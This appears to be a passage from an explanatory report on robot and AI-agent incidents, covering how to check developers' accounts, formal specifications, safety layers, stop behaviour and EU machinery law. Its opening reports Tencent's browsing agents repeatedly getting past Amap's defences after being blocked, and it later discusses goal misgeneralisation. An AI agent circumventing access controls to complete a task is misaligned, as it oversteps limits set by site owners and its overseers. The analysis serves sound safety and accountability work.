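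The word "unintended" describes the behaviour relative to the ideal specification, not to the wording of the task or the limits the agents had to observe. TechRadar argues that if an evaluation asks for data that only Amap displays, behind defences that the agents can't legitimately pass, getting past them illegitimately is almost the only way to reach a correct answer. In that case, Tencent's design specification rewarded behaviour that Tencent did not intend.

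The agents kept trying new methods after being blocked, so they were pursuing an outcome in the strict sense, but somebody had assigned them that outcome. A column in Mint reports the agents' own explanation, that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. This fits the traffic, though any assistant would probably write the same thing. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the researchers could not determine whether an agent had read a result or completed its task.

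### Incentives, hindsight and limited knowledge

Companies can have different reasons to slant their accounts. A restaurant chain wants customers to believe that its robot is safe, while a start-up may gain more from a robot that seems to have a will of its own. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that robot-combat promoter Cix Liv posted a clip of his robot thrashing on a crane, said that it "completely lost his mind" and asked people to make the video go viral to pay for repairs. Nobody has independently verified the clip. His request doesn't prove that he staged the incident, but a duller description would have earned him less money.

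A developer's incentive doesn't make a statement false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. An admission carries more weight when it harms the company, as Tencent's did. Kivokurtsev blamed one of his own engineers, but forgetting to shut a gate is a forgivable mistake, and the story also advertised a robot that could find its way to the road.

Hindsight can change what developers say they wanted. Promobot's blog post called the exit a successful test of the new navigation system because the robot had hurt nobody and was unharmed. Yet the company's website listed as an advantage over human promoters that the robot "will not be confused and stray", and by that standard the test had failed. A test plan written beforehand would have shown which standard the engineers were using that day, and an investigator should prefer such documents to later explanations of their intentions.

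Hindsight also makes one cause look obvious. Once people know that the gate was open, that seems to explain the whole incident, and few ask why the robot had no boundary, why nobody was watching it or why it did not stop at the kerb.

Even an honest developer may not know what program a robot was running. Unitree sold the hardware of the G1 that kicked the engineer and could not account for a program that the buyers had developed. In Liv's clip, he first asks his colleagues what they had run. When several people can start a program on the same robot, the person who speaks to the press may be guessing.

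Sometimes developers give no account of the programming. A video from July 2026 appeared to show a humanoid robot called Joko kicking chairs in an Indonesian office. The Indian Express' *‘Robot uprising’ video goes viral* found no confirmation from the company or the manufacturer and could not establish which robot it was or where the video was filmed. In such a case even a self-serving statement would help, because it would at least identify a robot that somebody could examine.

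### What makes an account checkable

A checkable account contains details that could turn out to be wrong. To take an invented example, "the robot was running its second dance mode, 60 cm from the table" is easier to refute than "the space was limited". A log of the control app's commands would show which mode was active, when someone selected it, and how long the motors ran after the first stop command.

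Even without a log, staff could test the Haidilao accounts by running the normal and the vigorous dance several times each, with plastic plates, at the robot's usual distance from a table and at the shorter distance in the video. If the normal dance hits plates at the shorter distance, the lack of space is enough to explain the accident. If only the vigorous dance does, the employee's explanation is needed too. A learned policy would require more runs, all with the version in use at the time of the accident, since a later update may have removed the behaviour.

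Independent investigators need access to the system's internals and no stake in the result. Swarmchasers had no stake in protecting Tencent but could see only the traces that the agents left on outside services, while Tencent could see its own logs but had a reputation to protect. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, told the Mint columnist that companies could at least agree on which facts to disclose after an incident. For a robot, useful facts would include the exact instruction, the software version, the time of any stop command and every change made afterwards. Those four facts about Promobot's second exit would have let anyone judge whether the reprogramming should have kept it inside.

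In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Because the data must be recorded before an accident happens, the device would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. Investigators could then use them to work out how and why a robot caused an accident.

Storage is not much of an obstacle for simple robots. A robot that records 100 four-byte numbers 50 times a second produces 20 kilobytes a second, or about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Camera images take far more space, but the recorder could overwrite old data and keep only the last hour before a collision or a stop command.

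For Promobot, such a recorder could have shown whether the robot turned towards the gate just as a distance reading jumped, which would suggest a rule for steering towards open space. For the robot in Shaoxing, the name of the program might have been enough. If a robot uses a planner, the recorder could also store the current target. A learned policy often has no target to store, so the recorder would have to save the policy's camera images, instruction, random seed and exact version. Investigators would still have to rerun the policy to see how it behaves in changed circumstances, because inspecting the network doesn't yet reliably reveal a goal.

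If the manufacturer can edit a recorder's data or decide which part to release, the recording is no more trustworthy than a company statement, though it is more detailed. The data needs protection against tampering, and somebody outside the company needs the right to read it.

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, gives buyers and regulators a way to specify how transparent an autonomous system must be. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A bystander may only need to know that a robot is recording, while an investigator needs the recording itself. Before buying delivery robots, a hospital could require them to reach a certain level for investigators.

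The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A high level means that investigators should have the material to check the company's explanation of a particular accident, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is correct.

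## How precise specification makes robots safer, and where it falls short

Promobot drove into the street because its instructions didn't tell it to stop at an open gate. A precise specification addresses such cases before the robot runs by stating what the robot must and must not do in terms that people or programs can check. For example, an engineer can check "keep every part of the robot inside these four lines" against a log of positions, while "take care near the gate" is too vague to check.

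### Four versions of one specification

The invented pen from earlier is 4 m square with an opening in one wall, and its robot drives at about 0.3 m per second. The engineer first instructs the robot to "avoid obstacles". This prevents collisions, but the opening is not an obstacle, so a robot that turns at random still has about a 90% chance of leaving within 15 minutes.

She adds "always stay inside region R", where R is the floor of the pen, stored as coordinates. R has an edge across the opening, so the robot must turn back there as it would at a wall. To follow this rule, the robot has to know where it is. If it estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the error is always 2% of the distance driven in the same direction, the estimate will be more than 5 m out after 15 minutes and 270 m of driving. Real errors partly cancel, but the robot could still be in the car park while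 its controller computes a position in the middle of the pen.

The next rule is "stop if position is unknown". The engineer has to define "unknown", perhaps as an estimated error of more than 5 cm. The rule won't stop a robot that somebody has picked up and put down outside the pen if the controller still computes a small error. Requiring the camera to see a marker on the pen wall every few seconds would catch most of those cases.

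A robot that can determine its position can stay inside R and still do work that nobody requested. The last rule, "stay still unless given an executable task", forbids this. A task is executable only if the objects are present, the robot has the skill and the route stays inside R. An engineer can program these checks into a hand-written controller. In a VLA, adding a sentence to the instruction did not make the robot wait, and training it to hold still did not teach it to refuse tasks with absent objects.

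The engineer keeps the earlier rules each time she adds one.

| Rule added | Failure it removes | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Driving into walls and people | Leaving through an opening |
| Always stay inside R | Leaving through an opening | Leaving because the position estimate is wrong |
| Stop if position is unknown | Driving on while lost | Unrequested work inside R |
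| Stay still unless given an executable task | Unrequested work | Harm done during a requested task, or by standing still in a bad place |

### The rules in temporal logic

English leaves the timing of these rules open. "Stop if position is unknown" could mean at once, which is impossible for a moving robot, or at some point. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". The second rule becomes

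G (inside R)

and the third, with a limit of half a second, becomes

G (error > 5 cm → F≤0.5 s stopped).

Written out like this, the third rule has a visible hole. A robot could stop for an instant and drive on, still lost. The engineer can close it with W, a weak form of "until":

G (error > 5 cm → F≤0.5 s (stopped W error ≤ 5 cm))

The robot must now stay stopped as long as its position is unknown, even if it remains unknown forever. The ordinary "until" would also require the position to become known again, which the robot cannot guarantee.

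A log can show the moment when a robot broke G (inside R), but it can never show that a robot broke "eventually deliver the parcel", because the delivery might still come. Rules that use F therefore need a deadline to be testable.

### Rules that nobody could keep

Rules that look reasonable one by one can conflict. Suppose the engineer adds "whenever the battery is low, eventually reach the charger", but the charger is in the corridor outside R. A program that searches for sequences of events satisfying all the rules will find only those in which the battery never runs low, so the engineer has to move the charger or redraw R.

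Other rules are consistent but beyond the robot's control. The robot can follow both "stay inside R" and "keep 1 m away from people" as long as nobody comes near, but a person who walks faster than the robot can corner it. Engineers can detect this with formal methods, which treat the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings. A program first marks every position in which a rule is broken. It then marks every position from which the person can force a marked one, whatever the robot does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. If the starting position is marked, no controller can keep the rules. The engineer might then weaken the second rule to "stop when a person comes within 1 m".

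Dividing the pen into 10 cm squares gives 1,600 possible positions each for the robot and the person, or 2.56 million combinations, which a computer can easily search. An arm with seven joints, each in one of 36 positions, has about 78 billion combinations, not counting the objects around it. The search also covers only a model of the robot and the pen, so its result may not hold for the real ones if the model is inaccurate.

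### A closed gate as an assumption

Most guarantees about robots hold only under assumptions. The engineer could write

G (gate closed) → G (inside R),

which promises that the robot stays inside as long as the gate stays shut. If somebody opens the gate, the left-hand side is false and the whole formula is true whatever the robot does. A robot that only avoids obstacles would satisfy it while driving down the road. Promobot may have kept every rule it had.

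A gate sensor that stops the robot would replace this assumption with another, that the sensor works. Engineers can make the new assumption easier to meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires a movable guard with an interlock to give a stop command whenever it is no longer closed. If any component of the guard fails, the machine must also stop or be prevented from starting, so a cut wire has the same effect as an open gate.

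The regulation also limits what a manufacturer may assume about people. Its risk assessment must cover the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that may result from readily predictable behaviour. Forgetting to shut a gate is readily predictable, so a manufacturer selling a robot under this law could hardly rely on the gate being closed and blame the person who left it open.

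### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

A separate safety layer can enforce some rules on any controller, including a learned one whose workings nobody understands. The controller proposes a movement. The layer predicts the result and either passes the command to the motors or replaces it with braking. It isn't enough to check that the next position lies inside R, because a moving robot may already be unable to stop in time. The distance from the robot's front to the edge of R must exceed

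vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and e the possible error in position. At 0.3 m per second, with a delay of 0.1 s, a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and an error of 5 cm, the robot needs 3 + 9 + 5 = 17 cm.

The layer works the same way whether the robot is turning at random, looking for a charger or pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, so it can protect people while engineers still disagree about the cause. The regulation has a similar requirement for autonomous mobile machines, whose control systems must carry out the safety functions themselves even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

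A safety layer can only check what it can measure, such as position, speed, force and the distance to a person. It cannot easily check whether anyone asked for the bowl to go on the plate. It also needs a fallback that is safe from every state it allows. Braking is usually enough for a slow robot on wheels. A humanoid is harder to make safe because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright.

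### What a humanoid should do when its remote fails

A humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 showed what can happen without a good fallback. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes it toppling onto its back and thrashing its arms and legs after its remote connection reportedly failed. Several engineers tried to hold it and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. The Italian news agency Adnkronos describes only the later part, when the robot was on the ground, moving its legs continuously after the remote had stopped working.

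Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) concludes from other reports that the incident was a technical malfunction, not a robot acting independently. That is likely, although the article names no manufacturer or investigator. But a malfunction explains the lost connection better than the thrashing. Wireless links often fail, and a robot that keeps moving afterwards either has a second fault or has no rule for what to do when the link drops. For instance, a balance controller designed for a standing robot might keep commanding recovery steps while the robot lies on its back.

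Online commenters on the video asked why the engineers had no button to shut the robot off. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop: cutting power immediately, stopping under power and then cutting it, and stopping with the power left on. Cutting power immediately suits a circular saw, but it would make a standing humanoid fall. If a 1.3 m robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m per second, though a limp robot would crumple and land more slowly. Locking the joints might keep the robot standing on level ground, but a bump could knock it over.

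So the default should depend on the robot's posture. If it is standing and its balance sensors work, it should keep balancing, lower itself to the floor and then cut the power. If it is already lying down, it should cut the power at once, because it cannot fall. If NDTV's account is right, the Beijing robot should have cut its power as soon as it landed. When the controller cannot tell which of these states the robot is in, every choice carries some risk, so people should be kept further away than the robot is tall. The stop button must also work without the remote, or a single failure would leave the operator unable to control the robot or stop it.

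Physical barriers still matter. Adnkronos reports that another humanoid at the conference picked up too much speed in a running trial, could not stop or turn, and crashed into the barrier beside the track.

The European Union's regulation addresses lost control links but doesn't fit balancing robots well. Remote-controlled machinery must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. It must also be stable enough not to fall, and a humanoid may fall if its legs stop immediately. The regulation's section on emergency stops allows protective movements, such as sitting down, but that section doesn't apply to travelling. A robot on show might not have to comply, because exhibitors at trade fairs may display machines that don't meet the rules if they put up a sign and protect people during demonstrations.

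### A robot that stopped in a police operation

Stopping is the wrong default in some places, even for a robot on wheels. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, had surrounded a house over an incident involving weapons when Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, arrived. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that it drove through the perimeter despite officers' warnings to turn back, then stayed where it was. According to the Romanian outlet Libertatea's *Scenă ireală în SUA*, the tactical team set off an explosive charge at a window and the suspect came out. Afterwards, a DoorDash employee took manual control and guided the robot into a truck.

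In *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, Prada (2026) joked that the robot had apparently decided the operation was no reason to be late. DoorDash said that the robot, Dot, had behaved as intended and "stopped and waited safely". According to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*, the company also said it was still investigating. DoorDash's statement explains why the robot waited but not how it came to be inside the perimeter.

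Stopping when the way ahead is unclear is a good rule on an ordinary street. It assumes that the robot stops somewhere safe and that somebody will sort out the problem soon, but neither was true in Chandler. It is less clear how much trouble the robot caused. KYMA's headline was *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), and Mediafax reports that the police had to change their plan for entering the house. In Libertatea's version, they gave up trying to move the robot and concentrated on the suspect. Driving off might have been worse if the robot had crossed in front of the officers.

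A rule to obey anyone who shouts "go back" would let any passer-by turn deliveries away. Recognising police tape would help, but only if the robot did so in time to stop. Dot can travel at 32 km/h, and from that speed it would need about 14 m to stop, assuming a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s² (both figures are invented).

A better remedy is a person who can view the robot's sensor data and drive it away. The European Union will require a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines where relevant. The function must alert a supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations and let them stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is off. In Chandler, the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician.

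Other delivery robots had already entered police scenes, though DoorDash's engineers may not have foreseen a siege. La Nación mentions a robot that entered a crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022 and two Serve Robotics machines that drove into a police incident earlier in 2026. After such reports, manufacturers can no longer call a police cordon unforeseeable.

### Objections to relying on specifications

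No specification is complete. Nobody can list every situation a street will produce, and under the European Union's own regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet all the objectives, the design must come as close as possible. A specification can still cover unlisted situations if it limits the result instead of naming the cause. "Always stay inside R" applies to an open gate, a broken panel and causes that nobody has thought of. But the choice of limits remains incomplete. For example, a rule that keeps Dot on the road doesn't help when the road itself has become dangerous.

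Adding rules also makes a robot more likely to stop when it doesn't need to. In a crowd, every path may look unsafe, so the robot stands still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. False alarms also add up across rules. Suppose a robot has 20 rules and each wrongly stops it in 1% of minutes, independently of the others. It would finish only about 5% of its 15-minute jobs without a needless stop (0.99³⁰⁰). Staff who have to restart it all day will look for a way to switch the rules off, which would leave it with no protection.

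This objection is strongest against specifications that contain only prohibitions, because a robot that never moves satisfies them all. Adding a requirement such as "deliver within ten minutes unless a person blocks the way" lets a checker detect rules that leave the robot no way to do its job. Engineers can also replace some stops with slower movement, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Some conflicts between rules will remain, and designers have to decide openly which rule takes priority.

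Goal misgeneralisation is a harder problem, because a better-written reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent. But a rule that a safety layer enforces during use does not depend on what the policy learned, so it would keep the agent out of a forbidden area even if the policy steered there every time.

But the layer cannot make the policy pursue the right outcome. A hospital robot that has learned to take every parcel to the same ward could obey its speed and position limits and still leave a patient without medicine. A capable policy with a wrong goal may also find harmful actions that the limits don't rule out. The layer prevents some of the damage, but designers still need tests that reveal which goal the policy has learned.

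The layer's log can help with those tests. In the invented pen, only 2.5% of a randomly turning robot's contacts fall at the gap. If the layer blocks movements at the walls and at the gap alike, and 60% of the blocked movements are at the gap, something other than random turning is drawing the robot there, though it could still be a reactive rule that steers towards open space.

### What law and standards require

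The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, which relays a notice from Cyprus's labour inspectorate, gives 14 January, the date in the regulation until it was corrected in July 2023. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay there. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by other EU product rules, so it probably won't apply to most robot vacuum cleaners.

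If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and is designed for some degree of autonomy, the European Union requires that its control system not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". This comes close to a legal ban on off-task behaviour, provided that the manufacturer has defined the task and the space. The limit on movement space is easier to enforce than the limit on tasks because a safety layer can check it. The requirement may not cover a policy that stops changing once training ends, since such a policy arguably doesn't evolve. Whatever the control system, a machine must also not start unexpectedly, errors in its logic must not create hazards, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command.

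An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Autonomous machines with software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The law reserves these records for showing an authority that the machine complies, so they may not help an outside investigator who wants to know why a robot left its enclosed zone.

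The regulation gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety layer separate from the learned policy. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The manufacturer of a conventional logic unit can avoid this assessment by following a suitable harmonised standard, which the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. A company can therefore let a learned policy choose the movements and use a simpler program, which is also easier to verify, to stop the robot.

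The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, changed how these rules fit with the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying separately under the AI Act. The European Commission has to add them through further legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The requirements will cover matters such as risk management, data, technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on how the Commission writes them.

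The start date remains January 2027, and the change may affect few robots at first. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland paper, includes the British government's view that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count as a safety function. On that reading, a learned policy that chooses which object to pick up could fall outside the new requirements unless its failure would endanger somebody.

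ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including its surroundings. This division is useful for addressing off-task behaviour because a sound robot can still be dangerous in badly arranged surroundings, as the dancing robot was beside a restaurant table. The revision states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and includes earlier guidance on people working next to robots. Like IEEE 7001, ISO 10218 is voluntary.

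ISO 10218 developed around robot arms that are bolted down and have brakes, so cutting the power usually leaves them where they are. Humanoids need different rules for stopping, falling and losing a connection. ISO has a separate project for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025. A draft does not give manufacturers the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. Until there is a harmonised standard for balancing robots, each manufacturer has to justify its own choice of what the robot does when the remote stops working.
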